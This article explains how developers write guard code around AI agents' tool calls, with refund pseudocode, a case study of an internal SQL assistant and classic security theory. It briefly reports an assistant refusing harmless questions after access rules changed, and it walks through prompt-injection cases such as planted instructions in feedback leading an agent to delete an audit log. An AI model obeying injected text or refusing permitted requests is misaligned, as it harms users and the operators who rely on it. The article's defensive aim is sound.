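# Custom guardrails for AI agents: authorisation and validation code written by developers

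## What custom guardrails are and when built-in checks are not enough

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A custom guardrail, or guard code, is a check on those actions that developers write for their own application. It allows, denies, changes or holds a proposed action or its result according to that application's rules. For example, a shop may refund an order only to the customer who placed it.

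Agents also come with controls that developers don't have to program. Model providers train their models to decline certain requests, cloud platforms filter text, and agent products let users list forbidden commands. These built-in checks are enough for some applications, but not when a decision depends on a fact that only the application has.

### One tool call, from request to result

Take a shop's support agent. A customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for 60 euros back, and the developers have given the model a tool, which is a named function, called `issue_refund`. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the loop:

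1. The application sends the model the customer's message along with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The model never receives the function's code.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names the function and gives its arguments, here `order_id: 4417` and `amount: 60`. No money has moved yet.
3. The harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, reads the name and arguments out of the response and runs the function. The function instructs the payment company, and the customer gets 60 euros. A change like this one, outside the model, is a side effect.
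4. The harness sends the function's result back to the model in a new request. The model either proposes another tool call, and the loop goes round again, or it ends with a reply to the customer.

Custom guardrails go between steps 2 and 3. The application's own code runs the function, so its developers can put any test they like in front of it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which presents a firewall for tool calls, claims that most current agent software forwards the call with little or no check. The paper gives no count to support this, and it is recommending its own tool. But its reason for checking calls before they run is sound, because a log records a refund only after the money has gone.

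Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. The developer's code can inspect the results but can't stop the call.

Checks can also run at other points. Microsoft, which is promoting an open specification for agent controls, lists eight: when the agent starts up, on the user's input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. A check on the customer's message runs before there is any tool call to examine. A check on the tool's result can keep data the tool has read from reaching the model, but it can't reverse a payment. A check just before the tool call can examine the exact arguments and block the call before it has any effect.

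The results in step 4 carry their own risk, because they enter the model's input as text that a stranger may have written. Prompt injection occurs when the model treats such text as instructions. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Someone has planted an instruction in the feedback, and the model proposes a database query that lists the users and then deletes the audit log. The user asked for nothing improper, and the agent had a legitimate connection to the database. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools, exposes the model to more outside text, because another company may run the server.

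### What the built-in checks inspect

A trained refusal happens inside the model, which replies in words and proposes no tool call, so the harness has nothing to run. The model can base the refusal only on the text it is given: the conversation, the tool descriptions and any earlier results. If a user asks for a refund on order 4417, the request itself doesn't show whether that user placed the order.

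Provider content filters are separate classifiers that scan text entering and leaving the model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes filters for harmful content, topics the customer has ruled out, particular words and sensitive information. The filters check the prompt first. If it fails, the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer; otherwise, the filters go on to check the model's response. Microsoft offers a similar set in its Foundry platform, with categories such as hate, violence, self-harm, personal information and attempted prompt attacks. As of June 2026, Foundry could also scan tool calls and tool results, but only as a preview feature and only for agents built in its own agent service. An agent's filter configuration entirely replaces the model's, so Foundry does not scan tool calls for violence, for example, unless the agent's own configuration includes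 that check. Most of the filter categories describe kinds of text, and an instruction such as "refund 60 euros" does not fit any of them.

Agent frameworks, the code libraries with which developers build agents, supply more flexible guardrails. *Guardrails and human review*, the guide for OpenAI's Agents SDK, distinguishes checks on input, on output and on individual tools. The framework runs whatever code the developer supplies for these checks, so a tool guardrail that contains a shop's refund rule is already a custom guardrail. However, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. A developer can also run an input guardrail in parallel with the main agent to save time, but the agent may already have started work when the guardrail detects a problem. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises developers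 to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

Finished agent products come with permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule allows a tool call, denies it or asks the user to confirm it. A rule can match the tool's name, the value of a single argument or the text of a shell command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. Anthropic says a deny rule that matches command text covers the way the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". In an automatic mode, a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user, but deny rules and explicit ask rules still run first.

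A sandbox works at a lower level, where the operating system confines a running process to certain files and network hosts, so the limit holds even if a command does more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed shell commands in Claude Code can by default write only inside the working directory, but they can read most of the computer, including stored credentials unless the user blocks them. Each new network domain needs approval. The sandbox filters network access by hostname and doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic argues that both file and network limits are necessary, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the keys it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

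This sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic notes that other built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks (code that the product runs at set moments, such as before a tool call) come under the same boundary only if the user confines the whole program. For a refund, the sandbox can control only whether the process may contact the payment company's server, and it must allow that contact for any refund to go through.

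### Facts that only the application holds

The refund of order 4417 can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The message is polite, the filters find nothing harmful, the arguments have the right types, the tool is on the allowed list and the payment server is a permitted host. But a different customer may have placed the order. Or the right customer may be asking for a 60-euro refund on an order that cost 80 euros, when the shop already refunded 50 last week. The new refund looks reasonable by itself, but it would bring the total to 110 euros, which is more than the order cost.

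In a third case, an agent that tidies a customer database proposes to delete an old record. The company's lawyers have put that record under legal hold, which means the company must keep it for a court case. The record's number doesn't show the hold. In all three cases, a check has to look up the deciding fact in the application's own data.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) found a matching built-in control for only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules retrieved from public instruction files for Claude Code, a coding agent. One rule permits the command that publishes a software package only as part of a release. A deny rule would block every release, and an ask rule would interrupt every time, because neither checks whether the command is part of a release. Another rule requires all members of a team of helper agents to shut down before the agent deletes the team, but the permission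 system has no access to their status. By contrast, a single deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials" because the instruction names one exact command.

That contrast gives a fairly usable test for whether a rule needs custom code. If the rule depends only on a tool's name, a command, a path or a hostname, a built-in control may well be enough. If it depends on ownership, running totals, the status of a record or an earlier approval, someone has to write code to look that up.

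Whether an action is safe can also depend on what the agent has already read. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that posts meeting summaries to Slack. Its access token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks whether the token may post to Slack but doesn't track what the agent has read, so the harness or the guard code has to track it.

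AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* lists four gaps that remain when filters surround only the model:

- Tool arguments go straight from the model's proposal to execution without a check.
- Outside data comes in through tool results and MCP servers, and it can influence the agent before any filter has evaluated it.
- The agent may take inaccurate or misleading content as authoritative and give skewed advice, for instance on lending or health.
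- In a system of several agents, one faulty component can pass bad data on to the rest.

AWS sells the filter it proposes as the remedy, and the sample code in the same post shows the filter's limits. Just before a tool call, the code sends each text argument to the content filter. It skips numbers, so the amount of a refund goes unchecked, and even a filter that read "60" would have no record of last week's 50. A filter for harmful content also seems unlikely to catch a wrong interest rate from a plausible website, which is the third gap on AWS's list. AWS does say in the post that an agent should already have "validated business logic", and it suggests local checks at the same point in the loop. That is the right place for a check, but developers still have to supply the facts it needs.

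### Authentication, authorisation, validation and approval

Guard code answers several different questions about a tool call, and a call can pass on one and fail on another.

Authentication establishes who is making the request. When the customer logs in, the shop's session records them as customer 881. This customer is the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts. The harness has to take the customer's identity from the session. A customer number that the model writes into a tool call doesn't authenticate anyone, because the model may have copied it from any text in the conversation.

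Authorisation determines whether a party may perform a given action on a given resource at the moment of the request. For example, customer 881 may request a refund on order 4417 if the order database lists customer 881 as the buyer.

Validation checks whether the values are well formed and make sense under the application's rules. The refund amount must be a positive number and must not exceed the price minus earlier refunds. The tool's schema covers only the easiest part of this, by declaring that `amount` is a number.

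Approval holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. For example, a shop might want a member of staff to confirm any refund above 200 euros. In OpenAI's guide, the developer marks a tool called `cancel_order` as needing approval. When the agent calls it, the run pauses, records the pending call and returns a saved state. The application resumes from that state once it has a decision. The sample code immediately approves every pending call in a loop, which is fine in a demonstration but would leave out human review if a developer copied it unchanged.

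Suppose customer 881 logs in and asks for the correct amount on a neighbour's order. Authentication and validation both pass, but the call should still fail. An employee whose approval screen shows only an order number and a sum would probably approve it too.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The easiest way to state the ownership rule is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application sends to the model: "Only refund orders that belong to the customer." The model will often comply, but it receives this instruction as text alongside the customer's message, retrieved documents and tool results, any of which, as Microsoft points out, an attacker may have written. The model bases its next output on all of this text, so the instruction makes an improper call less likely but can't block one that the model proposes anyway. A model that never received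 the buyer's identity also can't check whether the order belongs to the customer.

A rule in code runs after the model proposes an action. For a refund, the program looks up the order and runs the refund function only if the buyer is the logged-in customer. Nothing written in the conversation can change that check, provided that the customer's identity comes from the session. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own product, where instructions shape what Claude tries to do and permission rules determine what Claude Code allows.

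Yan adds that ordinary code fails to compile or fails a test when something is wrong, but a written instruction gives no such feedback, so a developer can write "never" and believe that a control exists.

Prompt rules are still useful because they prevent many calls that code would otherwise refuse, and because some rules can't be written as code. For example, "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgement about what counts as a secret. Microsoft acknowledges that custom logic gives stronger guarantees for deterministic checks, but complains that teams bury it in application code, where others find it hard to audit, reuse or move to a new framework. The complaint is believable, though Microsoft has an interest in making it because its specification is meant to fix this problem. Even well-written checks apply only to the calls that reach them, and they can be wrong about those.

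### Kinds of evidence

Security theory can prove which rules guard code can enforce under stated assumptions, but not whether a given program meets those assumptions. Measurements of running systems test one of them, that actions reach the guard code. For example, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, replay a fixed set of actions without a language model and compare a control's own records with what the operating system observed. Their method does not assess whether the rules are good.

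Benchmarks test agents or checks on prepared tasks and attacks and count the outcomes. The figures depend heavily on who prepared the tasks. Yuan and colleagues report that their firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they curated and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. They acknowledge that it may miss variants it has no pattern for. Only studies of people can show whether an approver notices a bad request.

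Public code shows what developers write. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Such samples leave out private company systems, where most refunds presumably happen. Fault reports show how guard code breaks, but they cover only the faults that somebody found and wrote up. Incident reports, such as those on the data deletion at the software company PocketOS, show that a failure can do damage outside a laboratory. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody counts the calls that went well.

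## The kinds of checks, worked through on a refund tool

A developer can build the shop's refund guard one check at a time. Suppose customer 881 has signed in and asks about order 5120. She paid $80 for it: $45 for a lamp, $30 for a vase and $5 for a bowl. The shop delivered it twelve days ago and has already refunded the vase, so $50 remains. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, caps each refund at $100 and requires a member of staff to approve any refund above $40.

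The pseudocode guard below checks each call to `issue_refund(order_id, amount_cents)`. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses guards of this kind, small Python functions that test a call's arguments against the database. `deny` stops the call and sends the model a message. Each example call passes all the checks before it.

### The arguments, the customer and the order

```
def guard_refund(session, order_id, amount_cents):
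    if not is_order_number(order_id) or not is_whole_number(amount_cents):
        return deny("Give an order number and a whole number of cents.")
    if amount_cents < 1 or amount_cents > 10000:
        return deny("amount_cents must be between 1 and 10000.")
```

The model proposes a refund of -500 cents. The amount is a whole number, so it matches the type in the tool's schema, but a payment system might treat a negative refund as a charge. The range check rejects it, along with any refund above the $100 cap. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires servers to validate all tool inputs, so a server needs this check even if the harness has one too.

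Limits are easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the policy language that AWS uses for agent tools, gives a sample rule for refunds of "$500 or less". The code tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. Replacing `<` with `<=` fixes the error. A developer can find this kind of error by testing refunds at the limit and one cent on either side.

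```
    customer = session.signed_in_customer
    if customer is None:
        return deny("The customer must sign in first.")
```

Now suppose the arguments are valid, but the customer's session has expired. The guard blocks the refund because nobody has authority over the order. The tool deliberately has no `customer_id` argument, so the model can't supply one. The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) likewise recommends enforcing rules inside the tool, using context that the developer sets. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes an agent framework add-on that blocks every tool when it can't identify the user.

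```
    order = orders.find(order_id)
    if order is None or order.buyer != customer.id:
        return deny("There is no such order on this account.")
```

Next, the signed-in customer mistypes a digit, and the model proposes a refund on order 5121, which belongs to customer 902. The guard refuses with the same message whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so nobody can use the message to find out which order numbers are real.

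Some policy systems can't make this check by themselves. In AgentCore, the AWS service that puts a gateway between agents and their tools, an ordinary rule can test the user's identity and the tool's arguments. Neither one shows who bought the order, so a developer has to write code to look that up, either in the tool itself or in another component.

```
    if order.status != "delivered" or days_since(order.delivered_on) > 30:
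        return deny("This order is not eligible for a refund.")
```

The customer also owns order 5098, which the shop delivered 41 days ago. A refund request for this order passes the ownership check but fails the order-state check, because the refund window is 30 days. To write the second check, the developer must decide whether the 30 days run from purchase or from delivery, which the written policy may not specify.

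*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts retail rules that check the state of the system with airline rules that parse what the user has said in conversation, such as the reason for a cancellation. A database field is more reliable, since a customer who knows which reasons qualify can give one of them. On a customer-service benchmark, the paper's system refused requests over eligibility, missing verification or consent, refund arguments, item lists and the order of changes. These overlap heavily with the checks in this section.

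### The balance, the budget and earlier steps

```
    remaining = order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents    # 8000 - 3000
    if amount_cents > remaining:
        return deny(f"At most {remaining} cents remain on this order.")
```

The customer asks for $60. The amount is under the $100 cap, the order is hers and the refund window is open, but only $50 is left to refund, so the guard blocks the refund. It must read the balance from the database at that moment, because a figure from earlier in the conversation may be out of date. The database must also lock the order during a refund, or two calls that arrive together could both refund the same $50.

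```
    recent = refunds.total(customer.id, last_days=30)
    if recent + amount_cents > 20000:
        return deny("This refund needs a member of staff.")
```

A cumulative budget limits the total refunded across orders. Suppose the shop allows each customer $200 in refunds over 30 days, and this customer has already received $180 across several orders. A $45 refund for the lamp is within the balance of order 5120 but would bring her total to $225, which is over the limit.

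Two research designs build budgets into the permission. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) proposes a layer that issues a signed token for each permitted action. Its sample bank policy lets an agent use the `send_money` token once, within 30 seconds.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the budget before the agent reads any outside material. A language model turns the user's request and a fixed list of tools into a Contract, which sets out the permitted actions with their call budgets, the required steps, the acceptable sources for important arguments and the conditions for completion. Ordinary code then checks the Contract for consistency, and a ledger tracks how many calls remain. A request to refund one lamp should produce a budget of one refund call. However, the consistency check can't establish that the Contract matches the request, so a Contract that wrongly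 allows two refunds could pass.

Counting calls doesn't limit the money, since a single permitted call could still refund $100. The shop therefore needs the sum as well.

```
    claim = session.latest_result("assess_claim", order.id)
    if claim is None:
        return deny("Run assess_claim for this order first.")
```

The shop also requires an assessment before any refund. Its `assess_claim` tool takes the customer's description and photo and records which item is damaged and how much the shop owes for it. If the model proposes $5 for the bowl without an assessment, the proposal fails this check even though it passes all the earlier ones. The assessment is a required step for the model because it needs the customer's description and photo. The guard could do a simple lookup itself, as it does with the order record.

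AgentCap has the same kind of rule. An agent must hold a valid token for `get_balance`, from the same session, before it can obtain one for `send_money`. The token is evidence that AgentCap permitted the balance lookup, but it carries no information about the balance, so an agent could satisfy the rule even if the account were empty. The refund guard instead looks for the assessment's result.

### Where the amount came from

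```
    if amount_cents != claim.assessed_cents:
        return deny(f"The assessed amount is {claim.assessed_cents} cents.")
```

The customer was awarded $5 in the assessment for a chipped bowl. She then uploads a letter with the shop's logo, in which a supposed manager grants her $35 in compensation, and the model proposes a refund of $35. The refund is less than the remaining $50 and below the approval threshold, and the required assessment exists, but the guard rejects it because the figure comes from the letter.

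The same comparison catches a mistake in units. If the model writes `45` for a 45-dollar refund, the tool interprets it as 45 cents, which the range check accepts.

AgentCap checks provenance more generally. Developers mark security-sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and label each source of text as trusted or untrusted. AgentCap records which values came from each source and rejects a marked argument if its value appears only in untrusted text. It accepts a value that also appears in the user's request, so ordinary payments go through. Matching by value should work well for long account numbers, but a small amount can appear in trusted text by coincidence, which is why the refund guard compares the amount with one named field of one assessment.

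Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao trust the user's request because they are defending against strangers whose text redirects the agent. That suits a bank customer spending her own money. A refund comes out of the shop's money, so the customer's message can reasonably identify the order but shouldn't set the amount. Developers have to decide whether to trust the user's message separately for each argument, and a policy copied from another application may be wrong for theirs.

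TraceGrant requires evidence for arguments that determine what an action affects, such as an account or an amount, and handles message text separately. When there are several records to choose from, fixed code has to select one, because the language model's choice doesn't count as evidence.

The model's own statements shouldn't count either. *NOMOS* (2026) takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent reads and repeats a planted claim that the user has approved a transfer, rules still can't treat its statement as a fact. One example in *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a harness with its own permission system, is less strict. It lets a support agent send a reply without review if the model writes a confidence value of at least 0.9 in the tool call. A rule based on the ticket type, read from the ticket system, would avoid relying on the model's own statement.

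AgentCore has a commercial version of the check. A sample rule from AWS permits a transfer only if a balance lookup within the past hour returned the same account number. The rule stops the agent from sending money to an account number it has invented. But an account number from a planted invoice would pass if the agent had looked it up first, so the lookup tool needs its own check on which accounts it may return.

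### Approval and repeated calls

```
    if amount_cents > 4000 and not staff_approved(claim.id, amount_cents):
        return ask("staff", customer, order, amount_cents)
```

The lamp turns out to be broken too, and a new assessment awards $45 for it. The call passes every check so far, but the amount is above $40, so the guard holds the call until a member of staff decides.

The approval should cover only this refund. TraceGrant shows the approver the exact tool and arguments. If they accept, it creates a short-lived permission for one call with those arguments, then evaluates the call again. The refund guard should also recheck the refund after approval, because a colleague might have refunded the lamp by phone while the request was waiting. *NOMOS* uses up a confirmation on the first attempt, so a retry after a failure needs a new one.

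Liao and colleagues ask the user to approve the call. In the shop, a member of staff has to decide instead, because the customer is unlikely to refuse her own refund. Developers also have to test whether their framework actually pauses the call until someone answers.

Two claims of $25 and $20 would each fall below the $40 threshold, though together they come to $45. If the shop wants staff to review every customer who receives more than $40 in a day, the guard has to compare the customer's total for the day with the threshold, rather than each single amount.

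```
    return allow(key="refund-" + claim.id)
```

The last problem is a correct call that happens twice. The harness sends the $5 refund for the bowl, the payment company pays it, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The harness or the model then tries again. A second $5 refund still fits the remaining balance and matches the assessment.

The key prevents the second payment. The guard builds it from the claim, and the harness sends it to the payment company with the refund. If the company's service supports such keys, it responds to a repeated key with the first result instead of paying again. The key shouldn't come from the model or from the tool call's identifier, because either may change on a retry. `assess_claim` also has to return the same claim for the same damaged bowl, or a second assessment would produce a different key.

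The guard should look for an existing refund with this key before it checks the balance. Otherwise, a retry of the $45 refund would fail the balance check because only $5 is left, and the model might tell the customer that the shop had refused a refund it had already paid.

TraceGrant handles repeated calls by issuing a certificate for one exact call, which is used up when the call is sent. A retry needs a new decision under the remaining budget. The certificate therefore can't be reused, but if the reply is lost, the system still has to find out whether the first payment went through.

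### Checks after the call

```
result = payments.refund(order.payment_id, amount_cents, key)
record = payments.find(key)
confirmed = record.status == "succeeded" and record.amount_cents == amount_cents
log_outcome(session, order_id, amount_cents, key, record.status)
return {"confirmed": confirmed, "amount_cents": record.amount_cents}
```

The payment company's reply may contain the customer's card details, an internal risk score or free text. The model needs only the amount and the status, so the code builds a new result from those two fields. Listing the fields to keep is safer than listing those to remove, because a removal list would miss any fields the payment company adds later.

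In *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents*, Thomas uses the same technique for large results from a Google Maps tool. After the tool call, code saves the full result in the session and gives the model a small sample. Thomas does this to keep prompts short, but the method also works for private data. He advises telling the model that it has only a sample, because otherwise it may repeat the call to get the rest.

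A reply from the payment company doesn't prove that the customer has her money, because the refund may be pending or its amount may differ from the one the guard approved. TraceGrant confirms four things after a call: the tool and arguments match the certificate, the tool reported success, the observable result meets the Contract's conditions, and the evidence behind the arguments is still valid. It then blocks a final claim of success until every required step is confirmed in this way, except those the Contract exempts. For the refund, a second lookup at the payment company covers most of these checks. Until that lookup shows success, the agent should tell the customer that the refund is in progress.

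The log needs to record each of the guard's decisions, including refusals, as well as the outcome. A useful entry for the $60 call would include the customer, the order, the amount, the rule and the $50 balance at the time. Without the balance, nobody could check later whether the refusal was right. AgentCap creates the decision and its log entry in the same branch of code, so a developer can't add one and forget the other. Jin and colleagues require three entries, in order, for every call that runs: the permission decision, the start and the end. If a call has a start entry but no end entry, somebody should check what effect it had.

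### Allow, deny, ask or modify

The refund guard either allows a call, denies it or asks a person. A guard can also modify a call, for example by adding a limit to a database query that would otherwise return a million rows.

Modifying a refund is riskier. If the guard cut a $60 refund to $50 without telling the model, the model might tell the customer to expect $60. It is better to refuse the refund, give the limit and let the customer decide. A guard that changes a value should rerun all the checks on the new value and report the change to the model.

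The way a framework represents these outcomes can affect safety. In a Google Cloud sample, a function runs before the tool and can change its arguments. To deny a call, the function returns a dictionary, which the framework gives to the model as the result instead of running the tool. If the function returns nothing, the tool runs, so forgetting the `return` statement in Python would allow a call the developer meant to deny.

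TraceGrant separates final refusals from what Liao and colleagues call proof gaps, where the action is permitted but one of its arguments lacks evidence. When there is a proof gap, the agent receives a description of what is missing. In the shop, the model can fill the gap if an assessment is missing, but an expired refund window makes the refusal final.

The refusal message should make this difference clear. For the $60 call, it could read: "Refused. At most 5000 cents remain on order 5120. You may propose a smaller refund if the customer agrees." For the expired order, it could read: "Refused. The refund period has ended. Do not try another tool. Offer to pass the customer to staff."

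The Model Context Protocol recommends passing tool errors to the model with enough detail for it to correct the call. *NOMOS* returns the rule and the policy sentence behind it. Agentao instead tells the model not to attempt a denied action by other means. Detailed errors are useful when the model can fix the call, and Agentao's instruction is useful when the action itself is forbidden. Either message is only text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it, so a second tool that can issue refunds needs the same guard.

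A system can also restrict an agent after repeated refusals, which helps to contain an agent that keeps probing for a gap in the policy. In AgentCap, each refusal lowers the agent's trust score by 30 per cent. Three refusals in a row reduce the default starting score of 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274, at which point AgentCap cuts the agent off from its tools.

However, the sample rule for `send_money` requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal would block payments. At the default recovery rate, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back above the threshold. A shop whose customers often ask for a little too much would want to leave ordinary refusals out of the score.

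### Rules over attributes and their order

The refund guard is program code, but a developer can also write many of its rules as data for a separate program to evaluate. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules on a central server. About ten lines of code in the agent's application send each proposed call to the server and enforce its decision. A rule can use the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments, the target address and the session history to allow the call, deny it or send it for review. For example, a shop could permit `issue_refund` only for agents with the customer-support role, for at most $100 and at most once per session.

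The paper's list of attributes doesn't include the buyer of order 5120, so the application would have to supply it or check it separately. The application also reports the agent's identity and role to the server, and it has to get those values from the harness rather than the model. The paper describes the design and gives no measurements.

*NOMOS* restricts rule writers further. Each rule has an identifier, a type (prohibition or precondition), the tools it covers, a condition and the exact sentence of the written policy that it enforces. The condition must come from a fixed vocabulary of 34 conditions for three customer-service domains. Reviewers can therefore compare each rule with its policy sentence without reading arbitrary code, but a programmer has to add any condition that the vocabulary lacks.

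Once there are many rules, their order can decide the outcome. Agentao evaluates a call in this sequence:

1. Deny it if a fixed safety check rules it out.
2. Deny it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Deny it if a restriction for this particular run matches.
4. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule from the user or the host application.
5. If there is none, apply the first matching rule of the current permission mode.
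6. If there is none, ask for confirmation if the tool's description requires it.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

It is sensible to put the current run's restrictions before the general rules, so that a broad permission can't override them. The fourth step needs more care, because a host application's rule that allows all of the shop's tools would match `issue_refund` and end the evaluation before Agentao reaches the confirmation requirement. The developer has to place a narrower rule for refunds above the broad one.

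The last step also leaves a gap. Although Jin and colleagues describe the procedure as conservative and state that it refuses unknown tools, a known tool runs if no rule matches it and nobody has marked it for confirmation. Cedar, the AWS policy language, instead blocks any call that no rule permits, as Classmethod notes.

The refund guard allows a call only if it passes every check, so the sequence of the checks mostly doesn't matter. AgentCap combines its conditions in the same way. The sequence does affect which message the model receives and how many lookups the guard makes. It also affects privacy, because checking the balance before ownership would reveal how much remains on someone else's order. Staff review should come after the automatic checks, so that staff don't have to review a refund that a later check would refuse.

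### A read-only assistant that returned review scores

A tool that only reads data can still need authorisation. In *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, Platonov and Turner (August 2026) describe a case at their software consultancy, Evil Martians. The firm's internal application holds data on staffing, payments and reviews, and includes an assistant called Ocean. When an employee asks Ocean a question, the model writes a database query in SQL and a tool runs it. The tool accepted only a single `SELECT` statement, which reads data, and returned at most 500 rows. The developers had assumed that everyone in the company could already see most of the data.

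Then peer reviews moved into the application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean exposed them. The developers weren't sure, so they tested it on demonstration data by directly requesting active review assignments, including feedback and scores. Ocean returned all of this, along with a column of reviewers' names that they hadn't requested.

The test involved no attacker and no prompt injection. Elsewhere in the application, permission rules decided which records each employee could reach. Ocean's queries went straight to the database with the application's own access, so those rules never ran. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad access uses it on behalf of someone who has less.

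The developers considered several remedies. Removing SQL would have made Ocean much less useful, because employees asked questions that no fixed tool covered. They couldn't rely on database permissions, because SQLite has none for individual users. Rewriting each query to add the permission rules would have made privacy depend on a home-made query rewriter. They also built a prototype that generated a lookup tool from each permission rule. It worked, but they found it harder to audit than the rules it was meant to protect, and deleted most of it.

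Instead, they extended the permission rules that the application already had. For each table, a declaration now states which rows Ocean may return to the current user and which columns it may include. The declaration for peer reviews looks roughly like this:

```
table peer_reviews:
    rows:    active assignments where reviewer_id == signed_in_user.id
    columns: id, reviewee_id, reviewer_id, due_at, submitted_at, canceled_at
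```

The row rule corresponds to the ownership check in the refund guard, and it also takes the user from the session. The column list corresponds to the result filter. Both are necessary because an employee may be allowed to know that a review exists but not to read its score.

SQL remains available for tables that every employee may read in full. Before running a query, the SQL tool parses it to find every table it mentions. If any of them is restricted, the tool refuses and directs the model to a second tool, which accepts only a table name, exact filters, chosen columns, simple sorting and a row limit. The second tool applies the row rule and the column list itself. In one test, Ocean used it to find the employee's pending review, then used the returned identifier in ordinary SQL to find projects that the two people had shared. This took more calls than the original single query, but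 the results contained no feedback or scores.

The parser follows PostgreSQL's grammar, but the queries run on SQLite. A query that the two interpret differently might get past the table check, so the developers restrict Ocean to a tested subset of SQL that both accept. They have also switched off the time limit on queries while they wait for a library fix. They tolerate this in an internal tool but warn that a customer-facing one needs a limit.

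Ocean can't access a table without a declaration, which protects tables that developers add later. But a declaration that omits the column list exposes every column, including any private column added later. Platonov and Turner's conclusion that new data models won't leak by accident therefore seems right for new tables, but not for new columns in tables that already expose all their columns. The firm has a test that fails if a registered sensitive field appears in an explicit column list, but Platonov and Turner don't mention a check for omitted lists. Requiring a list in every restricted declaration, and reviewing public tables whenever they gain a column, would reduce the risk.

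The new rules worked, but Ocean also refused to answer harmless questions. When a user asked for all the reviews happening in the company, it said it had no tool for that. The developers changed the prompt to say that "all" means all the rows this user may see. Ocean then ran the query through the restricted tool and returned the permitted records. The access rules hadn't changed, so a bad prompt could at worst make the assistant less helpful.

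When the developers repeated the original request, the tool returned two assignments without feedback or scores. They checked the tool's result as well as Ocean's answer, which is a stronger test because a model may withhold data in one conversation and reveal it in the next. They now run fourteen tests with real model calls, and a test fails if Ocean attempts a forbidden SQL query, even if the tool rejects it. Evil Martians sells this kind of work and publishes no failure rate. Platonov and Turner acknowledge that the tests cover only failures they can already name.

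## What security theory says a check can and cannot guarantee

The permission rules at Evil Martians may have been sound, but Ocean's queries never went through them. Security researchers faced the same problem on shared mainframes in the 1970s. Their work and the theory that grew out of it distinguish what a check can guarantee from what it can only make likely.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run programs on the machine. The defence therefore had to be in the part of the system that controlled what those programs could access.

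Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what that user may do. A working version has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel showed how a real system failed to meet them. On the HIS 635 mainframe, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a device, the program called the operating system, which worked on the user's behalf with that check suspended. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

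The refund guard is short enough to read in a few minutes, but its decisions also depend on the login code and the order database, so a reviewer has to trust those too. If the agent has another tool that edits order records, it could increase its own refund limit by changing the amount paid. A coding agent that can write to any file in a project may be able to rewrite the guard itself.

Anderson also argues that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. For example, this applies to a nightly script that issues refunds without going through the guard. A reference monitor also depends on correct authentication, so even a perfect refund guard would allow a refund to a thief who had logged in with the customer's password.

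### Three principles for guard code

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They drew the principles from experience because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Three of the principles apply directly to guard code.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A harness that restarts after a crash and resumes its queued tool calls must therefore send them through the guard again. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify who made each request, which a tool server lacks if it treats all callers alike. Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If a guard looks up an employee's role once and keeps the answer all day, she can keep approving refunds after leaving the refunds team.

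Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that people are more likely to notice a missing rule. Suppose a developer adds a store-credit tool and forgets to write a rule for it. If the guard uses a list of permitted tools, the first call fails and somebody complains, but if it uses a list of forbidden tools, the call works and nobody has a reason to look. Agentao's final step, which allows a known tool when no rule matches, has this weakness. By the same reasoning, the guard should fail closed and refuse the refund if the order database doesn't respond.

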